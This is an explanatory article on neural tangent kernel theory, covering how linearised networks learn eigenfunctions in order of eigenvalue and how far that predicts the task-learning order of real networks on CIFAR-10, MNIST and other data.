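# Predicting which tasks neural networks learn first, and how far simplified models get the order right

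## How a linearised network learns, and why it learns some tasks first

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a score for "cat". Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs on a set of examples come close to the right answers. A loss function measures how far off the outputs are, for instance by averaging the squared errors. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. The target function is the rule that gives the right answer for every input, including inputs outside the training set. A task is a target function on a given kind of input or, for language models, a skill with its own test.

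Networks learn some tasks sooner, or from fewer examples, than others, and the resulting ranking is the learning order. It is hard to predict before training because nobody can solve the training equations for a network of practical size. Theorists therefore work with simplified models. The most studied is the linearised network, which keeps only the first-order effect of each weight on the output.

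A linearised network can be a very poor predictor of the real network's accuracy. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) trained a wide ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network reached 91.0% accuracy on new photographs, while its linearised counterpart reached 56.7%. But *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2021) found that the same tasks are often harder for both real and linearised networks, even when their accuracies are far apart. The way a linearised network learns helps explain how both findings can be true.

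### From a network to its tangent kernel

Close to any point, a smooth curve looks like its tangent line. The same holds for a network's output as a function of its weights. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output on input $x$ with weights $\theta$, and $\theta_0$ for the starting weights. The first-order Taylor expansion is

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

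The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$ lists, for each weight, the rate at which the output on $x$ changes as that weight changes. In a real network these rates change as training updates the weights, but the linearised network keeps them fixed at their starting values.

Take a toy network with two weights, $f(x)=a\tanh(bx)$, started at $a=b=1$. Its linearised version is

$$\tanh x + (a-1)\tanh x + (b-1)\,x\,(1-\tanh^2 x).$$

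This is still a curve as a function of $x$, and is linear only in $a$ and $b$. Chizat and colleagues stress that a linearised network is linear in its weights but generally nonlinear in its input. It can therefore learn complicated functions. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from the "deep linear network", which is linear in its input and nonlinear in its weights.

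Now suppose gradient descent takes one small step to raise the output on an input $x'$. The step moves the weights along the gradient at $x'$. The output on some other input $x$ then changes in proportion to the inner product of the two gradients (multiply them entry by entry and add up):

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0).$$

This is the tangent kernel, or NTK. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) named and analysed it. In the toy network, $K(1,1)=0.756$, $K(1,2)=0.794$ and $K(1,-1)=-0.756$, so a step that raises the output on 1 by a hundredth also raises the output on 2 by slightly more than a hundredth and lowers the output on −1 by a hundredth. This holds for any target function, because the kernel depends on the network and its starting weights, not on the labels.

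### The speed law

Let $r(x)$ be the current error on input $x$, meaning output minus target, and let the loss be half the average squared error over $N$ training examples. If the steps are small enough to treat time as continuous, the errors of a linearised network obey

$$\frac{d\,r(x)}{dt} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K(x,x_i)\,r(x_i).$$

Every error influences every other one, with the kernel as the coupling. The way to untangle the equations is to look for patterns of error that the right-hand side only rescales. Such a pattern $\phi_j$ is an eigenfunction of the kernel, and the factor $\lambda_j$ by which the kernel rescales it is its eigenvalue. An error with the shape of an eigenfunction keeps that shape and shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, which means exponential decay:

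$$\text{error along }\phi_j\text{ at time }t = (\text{error along }\phi_j\text{ at the start})\times e^{-\lambda_j t}.$$

Any error on the training set is a sum of eigenfunctions, and each term in the sum decays at its own rate, independently of the others. A term whose eigenvalue is zero never decays.

A training set of two photographs shows the effect. Let the kernel of each photograph with itself be 1.01 and the kernel between them 0.99, so the network barely distinguishes them. One eigenfunction gives both photographs the same output and has eigenvalue $(1.01+0.99)/2=1$, and the other gives them opposite outputs and has eigenvalue $(1.01-0.99)/2=0.01$. Training removes 90% of the error in a pattern in time $\ln(10)/\lambda$, which is 2.3 for the first pattern and 230 for the second.

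Suppose the labels are 1 and 0 and both outputs start at 0. This target is an even mixture of the two patterns. At time 2.3 the outputs are about 0.46 and 0.44. Both are near the average label of 0.5, but the network has barely learned to tell the photographs apart. At time 230 the outputs are 0.95 and 0.05. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and Dorrell and Latham (2026) state the general rule that functions are easier to learn when they give similar labels to similar inputs. Their paper, *Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression*, applies kernels to circuits such as the fly's olfactory system.

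Jacot and colleagues checked the speed law on 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The three largest eigenvalues of a very wide network's kernel were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. By the law, 90% of the error along these eigenfunctions should disappear after roughly 50, 2,130 and 2,950 units of time. The first eigenfunction is almost constant across the digits, which explains why its eigenvalue is so much larger than the second. They then trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the starting output only along the second eigenfunction. Wider networks followed the predicted exponential more closely, and their outputs changed less along other eigenfunctions.

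The error's components along the kernel's eigenfunctions each decay exponentially only under squared error. Other losses, such as the cross-entropy that most classifiers minimise, still act on the outputs through the same kernel. But their gradient with respect to the outputs is not proportional to the error, so the components no longer evolve independently.

### When the kernel stays constant

The analysis so far assumes that the kernel stays at its starting value. In a real network the gradients depend on the weights, so the kernel changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that, for random starting weights under a standard scaling, this change shrinks to zero as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. Roughly speaking, a very wide layer has so many weights that tiny changes to each can add up to a large change in the output. In the same limit, the kernel no longer depends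 on the particular random draw of weights, only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights.

At finite width, the kernel does change during training. When Jacot and colleagues trained four-layer networks for 200 steps on a simple function, the kernel grew visibly at width 500 and stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. Such growth need not change the order in which tasks are learned. If the whole kernel grows by a constant factor, so does every eigenvalue, which is equivalent to raising the learning rate. The predicted learning times are then all wrong by the same factor, but their order is unchanged. The order can change if some eigenvalues grow much more than others or if the eigenfunctions change.

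Width is only one route to a constant kernel. Chizat and colleagues showed that the scale of the output matters more directly. Subtract the network's starting output, so that training begins from zero, and multiply what remains by a large constant $\alpha$. To move the scaled output by 1, the underlying network now has to move by only $1/\alpha$. The weights travel about $1/\alpha$ as far as before, and over so short a distance the tangent-line approximation is nearly exact. Over a fixed training time, they proved, the difference between the real and the linearised output shrinks in proportion to $1/\alpha$. For squared error they also give a test that applies at the starting weights:

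$$\|f(\theta_0)-y\|\;\frac{\|D^2 f(\theta_0)\|}{\|D f(\theta_0)\|^2}\ll 1,$$

where $y$ is the target, $Df$ the slope of the output with respect to the weights and $D^2f$ its curvature. Training stays close to linear when the target is near, the slope steep and the curvature slight. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Nothing in it is special to neural networks, and Chizat and colleagues conclude that almost any smooth model can train this way at the right scale.

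They called such training lazy. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines training as lazy if the tangent kernel stays constant and rich if it changes. "Feature learning" is a more common name for rich training. Simon, Kunin and colleagues reproduce a small experiment that shows the difference. A network with 200 hidden neurons learns to copy a network with three, on two-dimensional inputs. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the larger network's weights grow and gather around the three directions that the smaller network uses. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely move, but the loss still falls.

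Real networks mostly fall between the lazy and feature-learning regimes. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, varied $\alpha$ over eleven orders of magnitude and found the boundary between the regimes at a value proportional to $1/\sqrt{h}$, where $h$ is the width, so a network a hundred times wider becomes lazy at a tenth of the $\alpha$. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the two regimes as ends of a continuum and finds tasks on which an intermediate setting generalises best. The word "lazy" is also somewhat disputed. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, show that as networks widen, the change in each neuron vanishes but the combined change across a layer does not.

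In the feature-learning regime, the kernel shifts towards the target function, so the network can need far fewer examples when the starting kernel suits the task badly. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. That is the usual explanation for the performance gap, the difference in accuracy between a network and its simplified model on the same task. In their 2026 overview, Simon and colleagues write that linearised networks often overestimate the number of examples needed, though they cite evidence that fine-tuning language models is close to linear.

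Whether a network does better with lazy training or feature learning can depend on its architecture. Geiger and colleagues found that fully connected networks, in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next, generally did better on image data with lazy training. Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the image, did better with feature learning.

Part of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from incomplete training rather than missing features. The linearised ResNet reached only 55.0% accuracy on its own training photographs. The linearised version of a wide VGG-11, another image network, scored 61.0% on the training set and 61.7% on new photographs, against 99.9% and 89.7% for the ordinary network. Chizat and colleagues trace the low training accuracy of lazy networks to poor conditioning, meaning that the eigenvalues spread over a huge range. By the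 speed law, much of the target lay along eigenfunctions that would have taken far longer to learn than the experiment lasted. They cite a linearised network designed to avoid this problem that reached 77.4%. The size of a performance gap therefore depends partly on how carefully the simplified model was built and trained.

### Why the same eigenvalues govern the number of examples

The eigenvalues in the speed law also determine which patterns a linearised network gets right on new inputs when it has as much training time as it needs but only a few examples.

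When examples are scarce, many different functions fit all the labels, and gradient descent on a linear model ends at the one that requires the least movement from the starting weights. Changing the output by one unit along an eigenfunction requires the weights to move a distance of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.01 requires ten times the movement of one with eigenvalue 1. The solution therefore uses eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first, even when the labels came from one with a small eigenvalue. The small-eigenvalue function enters the solution only when there are enough examples to rule out fits that rely on the others.

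Lavie and colleagues illustrate this without a neural network by fitting a curve with Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial for each degree. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the eigenvalue of degree $n$ is proportional to $1/(2n+1)$, so the eigenvalue of degree 10 is one twenty-first that of the constant (degree 0). The fit uses high degrees only for the part of the data that low degrees can't account for.

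Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, turned the idea into a formula. They define the learnability of a function as the average overlap between the target and what the model learns, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. For eigenfunction $j$ and $n$ examples, in the absence of any added penalty on the weights, it is approximately

$$L_j=\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\kappa},\qquad\text{where }\kappa\text{ solves}\quad \sum_j\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\kappa}=n.$$

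The number $\kappa$ works as a threshold that falls as examples arrive. The network has learned an eigenfunction once $\kappa$ drops well below its eigenvalue. The second equation reflects an exact theorem that the learnabilities of all the eigenfunctions add up to the number of examples. Each example therefore adds one unit of learnability, which is shared among the eigenfunctions. Raising one eigenvalue can only increase the learnability of its own eigenfunction and reduce that of the others, so no kernel is good at every task.

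Suppose the $k$-th eigenvalue is $1/k^2$. A learnability of 0.9 requires $\kappa$ to fall to a ninth of the eigenvalue. Solving the equation gives about 4 examples for the first eigenfunction and about 47 for the tenth. The tenth needs about 11 times as many examples as the first, but it takes 100 times as long to learn because its eigenvalue is 100 times smaller. Time and examples give the same order but quite different spacing, so even within the theory, the order in which tasks are learned is a more robust prediction than the gaps between them.

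The formulas also predict that the first few examples increase the test error on any eigenfunction with a small enough eigenvalue, because the model wrongly fits those examples with more learnable functions. In the $1/k^2$ case this happens to every eigenfunction except the first, so test error measured on very little data may be a bad guide to difficulty.

Training time and the amount of data both affect the same threshold, $\kappa$. For eigenvalues that fall off as a power law, Simon and colleagues show that $\kappa$ is roughly one over the training time while time is the limiting factor, and settles at a level set by the number of examples once data is. This accounts for the known observation that, in image networks, the error curves for small and large training sets coincide early in training and separate only when the smaller set begins to limit learning.

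Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, had reached the same ordering by a different calculation. Each additional example cuts the error by a larger percentage for eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues. Their predicted curves closely fit those of real networks, including a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden neurons on artificial data and a network trained on subsets of 8,000 handwritten digits. These networks were wide and trained on squared error, so the agreement confirms the theory under its own assumptions but doesn't show how well the order holds once the kernel changes.

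### What "learned first" can mean

Experimenters use "learns first" in at least three senses. On the task learned first, a network may reach a threshold in fewer training steps, need fewer examples for good accuracy on new inputs, or be more accurate after a fixed amount of training. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues use all three senses in one paper. They measure the steps until the training loss falls to 0.01, the number of examples needed to learn a given dividing line, and accuracy on new images after 100 passes through the training data.

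For pure eigenfunctions on a constant kernel the three agree, apart from oddities like the one above. Most tasks are mixtures of eigenfunctions, and the parts of a mixture are learned at different speeds. The alignment score condenses a mixture into one number by weighing how much of the target lies along large-eigenvalue eigenfunctions. Which of two mixed tasks the network learns first can depend on the fraction of its squared error a task must lose to count as learned. Suppose task A has 80% of its squared error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 and 20% along one with eigenvalue 0.01, while task B lies wholly along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.1. Task A loses half its squared error by time 0.5, and task B does so by 3.5. But task B loses 90% by time 11.5, while task A needs until about 35.

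Another weakness of counting steps to a training threshold is that it measures only fit to the training labels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that changes in the kernel help networks fit their training labels quickly but sometimes make them less accurate on new inputs. Step counts also depend on the learning rate. In the MNIST experiment above, the narrower networks appeared to converge faster than the wide ones. Jacot and colleagues attributed this to the growth of the kernel, and pointed out that the wide networks could probably have taken larger steps. Comparing tasks on one network with the same training settings avoids most of this problem.

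It also matters whether each task has its own network. In most laboratory experiments, researchers train the same architecture from scratch on each target function and compare the runs, whereas a language model learns all its skills in a single run with one set of weights. This difference matters less in the lazy limit. Jacot and colleagues showed that an infinitely wide network with several outputs behaves like several separate networks with one output each, and Bordelon and colleagues make the corresponding point for least squares.

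Sharing a network still affects learning in two ways. First, eigenvalues depend on how often each kind of input occurs, because the sum in the training equation runs over all the examples. If two tasks use inputs whose gradients do not overlap, a task that supplies 1% of the examples has eigenvalues 1% as large as they would be in a network of its own. A pattern's eigenvalue of 1 becomes 0.01, and the time to remove 90% of its error rises from 2.3 to 230. A skill can therefore be learned late simply because it is rare. The second effect occurs only with feature learning, where one task can change the kernel that all the tasks share and so speed up or slow down the others.

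### Comparing a predicted order with a measured one

Once there is a predicted order and a measured one, something has to express how well they match. The usual choice is a rank correlation such as Spearman's rho. Rank the tasks by prediction and by measurement, take the difference $d$ between the two ranks of each task, and compute

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

for $m$ tasks without ties. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly reversed ones and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Here are five invented tasks:

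| Task | Accuracy of linearised network | Accuracy of real network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 99% | +9 |
| B | 80% | 97% | +17 |
| C | 70% | 95% | +25 |
| D | 60% | 72% | +12 |
| E | 55% | 51% | −4 |

Every predicted accuracy is wrong, by 13.4 points on average, and on task E the real network does worse than its simplified model. But both columns fall from A to E, so every $d$ is zero and rho is 1. If the real accuracies on B and C were swapped, those two tasks would each be off by one rank and rho would drop to 0.9. Swapping the real accuracies on A and E instead would lower rho to −0.6.

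A model can also predict accuracies closely but get their order wrong. If five tasks have true accuracies of 80, 81, 82, 83 and 84%, and a model predicts 84, 83, 82, 81 and 80%, its average error is only 2.4 points, but its rho is −1 because it reverses the order.

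## Photographs labelled to be progressively harder for the linearised network

Theory predicts that a linearised network learns the eigenfunctions of its tangent kernel in order of decreasing eigenvalue. To test whether real networks follow that order, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues built tasks from these eigenfunctions. They kept the CIFAR-10 photographs but replaced the usual labels, such as "cat" and "ship", with +1 or −1, taken from one eigenfunction per task. Tasks built from eigenfunctions further down the list should be progressively harder for the linearised network.

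### Making the tasks

The procedure starts with a network at its random initial weights. Evaluating the tangent kernel on every pair of the 60,000 photographs, training and test sets together, gives a table with 60,000 rows and columns. Each eigenvector of this table assigns one number to each photograph. The eigenvector stands in for an eigenfunction, which would assign a number to every possible image. The eigenvectors are sorted from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. In task $j$, a photograph gets the label +1 if the $j$-th eigenvector is positive on it and −1 if it is negative. Computing the table for the largest network took up to 32 hours on four data-centre graphics cards.

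The experiment used three networks: a fully connected network (MLP) with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, a small early convolutional network called LeNet, and an 18-layer convolutional network called ResNet18. Each has its own kernel, and so its own list of tasks. LeNet's 400th task labels the photographs differently from ResNet18's 400th task, so the experiment allows comparisons between tasks for the same network, but not between networks.

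Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained the real and linearised versions of each network in the same way, for 100 epochs (passes through the training photographs) with a logistic loss, batches of 128 and a learning rate that started at 0.05. They did no tuning beyond checking that the real networks did well on ordinary photograph categories, so if anything the settings favoured the real networks. The two versions differed only for ResNet18, which contains batch normalisation layers that rescale signals using the statistics of each batch. The linearised version had these layers frozen at their starting values, which in effect switches them off.

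Keeping only the sign of an eigenvector changes the target somewhat. With both scaled to length 1, the signs and the original eigenvector have an inner product of about 0.78, compared with around 0.0001 for two random labellings. Squaring 0.78 shows that about 61% of the target's squared size lies along the intended eigenfunction. The other 39% lies along other eigenfunctions, so each task is a mixture made up mostly of one eigenfunction.

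### The same order, with the linearised networks ahead

Accuracy on new photographs fell with the eigenvalue for all three networks and their linearised versions. It was close to 100% on the first few eigenfunctions. ResNet18's accuracy dropped the furthest, towards 60% over the first 1,000 eigenfunctions, where guessing would give 50%.

The real networks also took longer to reach a training loss of 0.01 on eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues. The slowest tasks needed roughly 30 epochs on ResNet18, 40 on LeNet and 75 on the MLP. If an epoch covered CIFAR-10's standard 50,000 training photographs, it had about 390 steps, so 30 epochs was nearly 12,000 steps.

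The weights also moved further on the harder tasks, as linear theory predicts. On the hardest tasks, the cosine distance between the starting and final weights (one minus the cosine of the angle between them) was around 0.15 for ResNet18 and 0.6 for the two smaller networks, which correspond to angles of roughly 30 and 65 degrees. These movements are far larger than those in lazy training and much too large for the tangent-line approximation to be reliable, yet the predicted order still held.

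The two kinds of model did differ in accuracy, with the linearised networks scoring higher. On ResNet18's 400th eigenfunction, the linearised network reached 92.8% and the real one 64.7%. The gap was smaller for the MLP and LeNet, whose real and linearised versions all scored roughly 80% to 90% on their own 400th eigenfunctions. In most earlier comparisons on ordinary categories, the real networks were more accurate. On CIFAR-10, for example, a ResNet beat its linearised counterpart by 34 points.

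The choice of tasks partly explains this. The first 1,000 eigenfunctions are the top sixtieth of the full list, the ones that best suit the starting kernel, so a linearised network with tens of thousands of examples should do well on them. But the real network starts with the same kernel, so if it ends up less accurate, something must go wrong during training.

The order of difficulty was more consistent than the linearised networks' lead. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues switched to Adam, another popular training algorithm, accuracy again declined with the eigenvalue and the linearised networks stayed ahead. Accuracy also declined on MNIST digits, which they tried only with the two smaller networks, but LeNet's accuracy curve crossed that of its linearised version near the 500th eigenfunction.

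I̶n̶ all these runs the evidence is a broad trend, not a precise ranking.

 

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did not report a rank correlation, and they ran each eigenfunction from only one random start because recomputing the kernel took too much computation. Their plots support the claim that the 900th eigenfunction is harder than the 100th, but can't show whether the 410th is harder than the 400th. There is also little direct replication. *Experiments with Neural Tangent Kernel (NTK)* (2023), a set of programming notebooks by shreyansh26, re-implements the training runs as a learning exercise, but its documentation gives no results.

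### Alignment and its one-way bound

The alignment score, which rates a mixture of eigenfunctions with one number, has a simple formula. Write $y$ for the target and $c_j$ for its component along eigenfunction $\phi_j$. The energies $c_j^2$ add up to the target's total energy $\|y\|^2$, which is 1 for labels of ±1. The alignment of the target with the kernel is

$$\alpha(y)=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\big[y(x)\,K(x,x')\,y(x')\big]=\sum_j \lambda_j c_j^2.$$

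For labels of ±1 this is the average eigenvalue, weighted by energy. For a pure eigenfunction it is just $\lambda_j$. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also show that, for the tangent kernel,

$$\alpha(y)=\big\|\mathbb{E}_x\big[y(x)\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\big]\big\|^2,$$

so anyone can compute it by averaging the network's gradients, each multiplied by its label, without finding a single eigenvector.

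If the output starts at zero and the loss is half the average squared error, the averaged vector in the second formula is the direction of the first gradient step, and the alignment $\alpha$ is the rate at which the loss begins to fall.

The kernel norm measures how far the weights must travel to finish:

$$\|y\|_K^2=\sum_j \frac{c_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

In the standard theory, the guarantee on a linearised network's test error gets weaker in proportion to this norm, which makes the norm the better-founded measure of difficulty. It is also hard to estimate, because it depends on the smallest eigenvalues. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues therefore use alignment as a substitute, on the strength of the bound

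$$\|y\|_K^2\;\ge\;\frac{\|y\|^4}{\alpha(y)}.$$

The result follows directly from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which $\big(\sum_j c_j^2\big)^2$ is at most $\big(\sum_j c_j^2/\lambda_j\big)\big(\sum_j \lambda_j c_j^2\big)$, the squared norm times the alignment.

A low alignment therefore forces the norm to be large, but a high alignment doesn't force it to be small. For example, if a target has 99% of its energy on an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 and 1% on another with eigenvalue 0.0001, its alignment is about 0.99, so the bound only requires the squared norm to be at least about 1. The actual squared norm is $0.99/1+0.01/0.0001$, or about 101. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call high alignment a good proxy for a small norm, which is more than their inequality supports.

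The two scores can rank tasks in opposite orders. A pure eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.1 has an alignment of 0.1 and a squared norm of 10, which makes it ten times harder than the mixture by alignment but ten times easier by squared norm. Alignment may still be the more useful score for a classifier. A linearised network removes nearly 99% of the mixture's squared error by time 3, but takes until about time 22 to do as well on the pure eigenfunction. The last 1% of the mixture's error takes thousands of units of time to remove, but it may hardly matter because a classifier only has to get the sign right.

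An upper bound on the norm requires knowing how quickly the target's energy falls as the eigenvalues shrink. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) assumes that $c_j^2$ is proportional to $\lambda_j^2$. Each term $c_j^2/\lambda_j$ is then proportional to $\lambda_j$, and the squared norm is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues, so small eigenvalues can no longer make it very large. This is a strong assumption, since in the example above the second eigenfunction could have only about a hundred-millionth of the energy instead of 1%.

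Low alignment is the safer signal. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) gives an example in which a recurrent network, which processes its input one time step at a time, had to reproduce a two-dimensional stimulus after a delay. The network's kernel strongly favoured a few patterns of activity over time, and the delayed response fitted them badly. The network failed to learn the full task by gradient descent. This is only one network on one task, so it doesn't show how reliably low alignment predicts difficulty in learning.

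### What the kernel does during training

Unlike the linearised network's kernel, the real network's kernel changes during training, so this change is a likely cause of the accuracy gap. To see how the kernel changes, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a LeNet on the 500th eigenfunction of its starting kernel. They measured how well each of the first 1,000 starting eigenfunctions aligned with the network's kernel before training and after 100 epochs.

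Every alignment rose because the network's gradients had grown overall. The values ranged from very roughly 100 to 10,000 at the start, and from about a million to a hundred million at the end. Alignment with the 500th eigenfunction rose much more than the others, which kept roughly the same proportions to one another. When LeNet and the MLP were trained on the 20th, 100th or 800th eigenfunction instead, alignment with that eigenfunction rose the most. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe this as the kernel rotating in a single axis, towards the target.

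Overall growth doesn't change the order of tasks. The spike could, but in these experiments each task has its own network and so gets its own spike. If training boosts every target by a similar factor, the starting order stays the same, but a much bigger boost for hard tasks than for easy ones would change it. Similar boosts are a plausible reason for the agreement between real and linearised networks, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

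Because the whole kernel grows during training, raw alignment is a poor way to compare kernels from different moments. A common remedy is to divide by the kernel's overall size, though the result depends somewhat on how one measures size. In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024), the nuclear norm (for a kernel, the sum of its eigenvalues) worked best, while two other common measures sometimes made alignment dip just before the loss dropped. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) reports that alignment rises more at larger learning rates and tends to jump while the sharpest curvature of the loss is decreasing.

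The 400th eigenfunction gave the clearest evidence that the kernel's change can do harm. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues compared three models on it: an ordinary ResNet18, its linearisation at the starting weights, and a linear model that used the trained ResNet18's kernel but not its trained output, so it had to learn the task from scratch.

| Model | Fit to training labels | Accuracy on new photographs |
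|---|---|---|
| Linearised, starting kernel | slow | 92.8% |
| Real ResNet18 | fast | 64.7% |
| Linearised, trained kernel | fast | 57.8% |

The two linear models differ only in their kernels. Replacing the starting kernel with the trained one made the fit much faster but lowered accuracy by 35 points. A kernel extracted after only a few epochs of ordinary training already gave much worse results than the starting kernel.

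A kernel can become better aligned with the target on the training set and still generalise worse, because gradient descent uses only the training labels. It can increase the kernel's similarity between two training photographs with the same label by exploiting details they happen to share. This improves alignment on the training set, but new photographs lack those details, so the benefit does not carry over to them.

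An experiment with shuffled labels supports this account. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), Göring, London and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with randomly shuffled labels, which left nothing to generalise. The two cases could not be told apart by how much the kernel changed, so a large change in the kernel is not evidence that the change is useful.

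Changing the kernel in the right direction does help. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) studies *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on new data. Forty pairs of small networks learned a task with 97 classes. A temporary penalty early in training pulled a network's kernel towards that of a separately trained teacher, and this made generalisation happen sooner. Because this was an intervention, it is better evidence of cause and effect than seeing alignment and accuracy rise together. But a network trained without a teacher has only its training labels to align its kernel with.

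Ordinary training doesn't generally find the best kernel available either. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) trained tangent kernels directly to minimise an estimate of their error on new data. These kernels matched or beat both the original networks and the kernels those networks had after training.

Such harm also occurs with real labels. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, varied the strength of feature learning by changing the output multiplier, and trained every network to at least 99% accuracy on its training set. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, an intermediate strength was best. In one case, test accuracy was 53.57% with the standard multiplier and 59.76% with one sixteenth of it, which makes feature learning stronger. Strengthening feature learning further lowered accuracy again. Their theory,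 for a two-layer network separating two clusters of points, attributes the decline to neurons that line up too closely with the training data early in training.

Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) offer a more specific explanation for fully connected networks in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*. They argue that feature learning tends to build the output from a few active neurons, which makes it less smooth. The class of a photograph barely changes when the image is slightly stretched or bent, so a smooth function suits it better. For very smooth random targets on a sphere in three dimensions, their formulas give an error for a one-hidden-layer network that falls as $n^{-3}$ with lazy training and $n^{-2.5}$ with feature learning, where $n$ is the number of examples. Eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues also tend to be smooth, so this may partly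 explain why the MLP did worse than its linearised version. It fits ResNet18 less well, since convolutional networks usually benefit from feature learning on images, and ResNet18 had the largest gap on the 400th eigenfunction.

### Real categories and larger training sets

The same three networks behaved very differently on a natural task. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into its first five classes and its last five, which gives a two-class problem they call CIFAR2. Here the real networks were significantly more accurate than their linearised versions, even after 200 epochs. The kernel again turned towards the labels, as the share of label energy on its top 50 eigenvectors shows:

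| Network | Share at the start | Share after training | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 26.0% | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| LeNet | 25.8% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| ResNet18 | 22.7% | 96.7% | 81.4% |

The calculation used 12,000 training photographs, so a random labelling would have only about 0.4% of its energy on 50 eigenvectors. The starting kernels suited real categories far better than chance, but they did not predict which network would do best. ResNet18 started with the lowest share of energy on these eigenvectors and ended with the highest accuracy. Any success the starting kernel has in ranking tasks for one network therefore doesn't extend to ranking different networks on the same task.

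The real networks' advantage on CIFAR2 also depended on the amount of data. With around a thousand training photographs, real and linearised networks differed little, and the gap opened mostly with larger sets. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' explanation is that a network can fit a few examples without moving its weights very far, and the linear approximation is good over short distances. Göring and colleagues found a similar pattern with a wide ResNet on the full ten-class problem, where the network and its kernel had comparable errors up to about 10,000 examples.

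Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how the gap between a network and its kernels grows with more data. They used a large collection of synthetic but realistic pictures of dogs and horses, and fitted the test error to a power law $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples. The exponent $\beta$ was 0.307 for a convolutional network, 0.185 for its starting kernel and 0.213 for the kernel of an infinitely wide version. Ten times as much data cuts the network's error by about 51% and the starting kernel's by about 35%, so the ratio between the two errors grows by roughly a third. The network still outperformed the infinite-width kernel when they changed the width, the learning rate and the training algorithm within practical ranges.

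They attributed the network's advantage to a kernel that keeps improving. A kernel taken from a network trained on $n$ examples and fitted to the same examples performed about as well as the network. But when they froze the kernel after 16,000 or 64,000 examples and fitted it to larger sets, the exponents were only about 0.10. The kernel also improved throughout training. For about the first 140 batches, or half an epoch, the network and its linearised version had nearly the same test error. After that their errors diverged, and the kernel improved at a steady rate on logarithmic scales. Training improved the kernel on dogs and horses for as long as the network still had much to learn, whereas ordinary training on the 400th eigenfunction had ruined the kernel within a few epochs.

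The type of target function matters as much as the amount of data. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) proves that the tangent kernel is close to the best possible method for smooth targets. It also proves that, for certain rapidly oscillating targets, the kernel is exponentially worse than a method matched to the network's architecture. In one test, raising the number of examples from 2,000 to 5,000 reduced the kernel's error from 0.95 to 0.76 and the matched method's error from 0.005 to 0.00005.

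Differences this large between kinds of task can change the order of the tasks as well as the accuracies, as an example from Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' figures shows. The real ResNet18 scored 81.4% on CIFAR2 and 64.7% on its 400th eigenfunction, so CIFAR2 was the easier task. The linearised ResNet18 scored 92.8% on the eigenfunction and well below 81.4% on CIFAR2, so the eigenfunction was easier for that network. The order of the eigenfunctions alone is the same for both networks, but the orders differ once a natural task is included.

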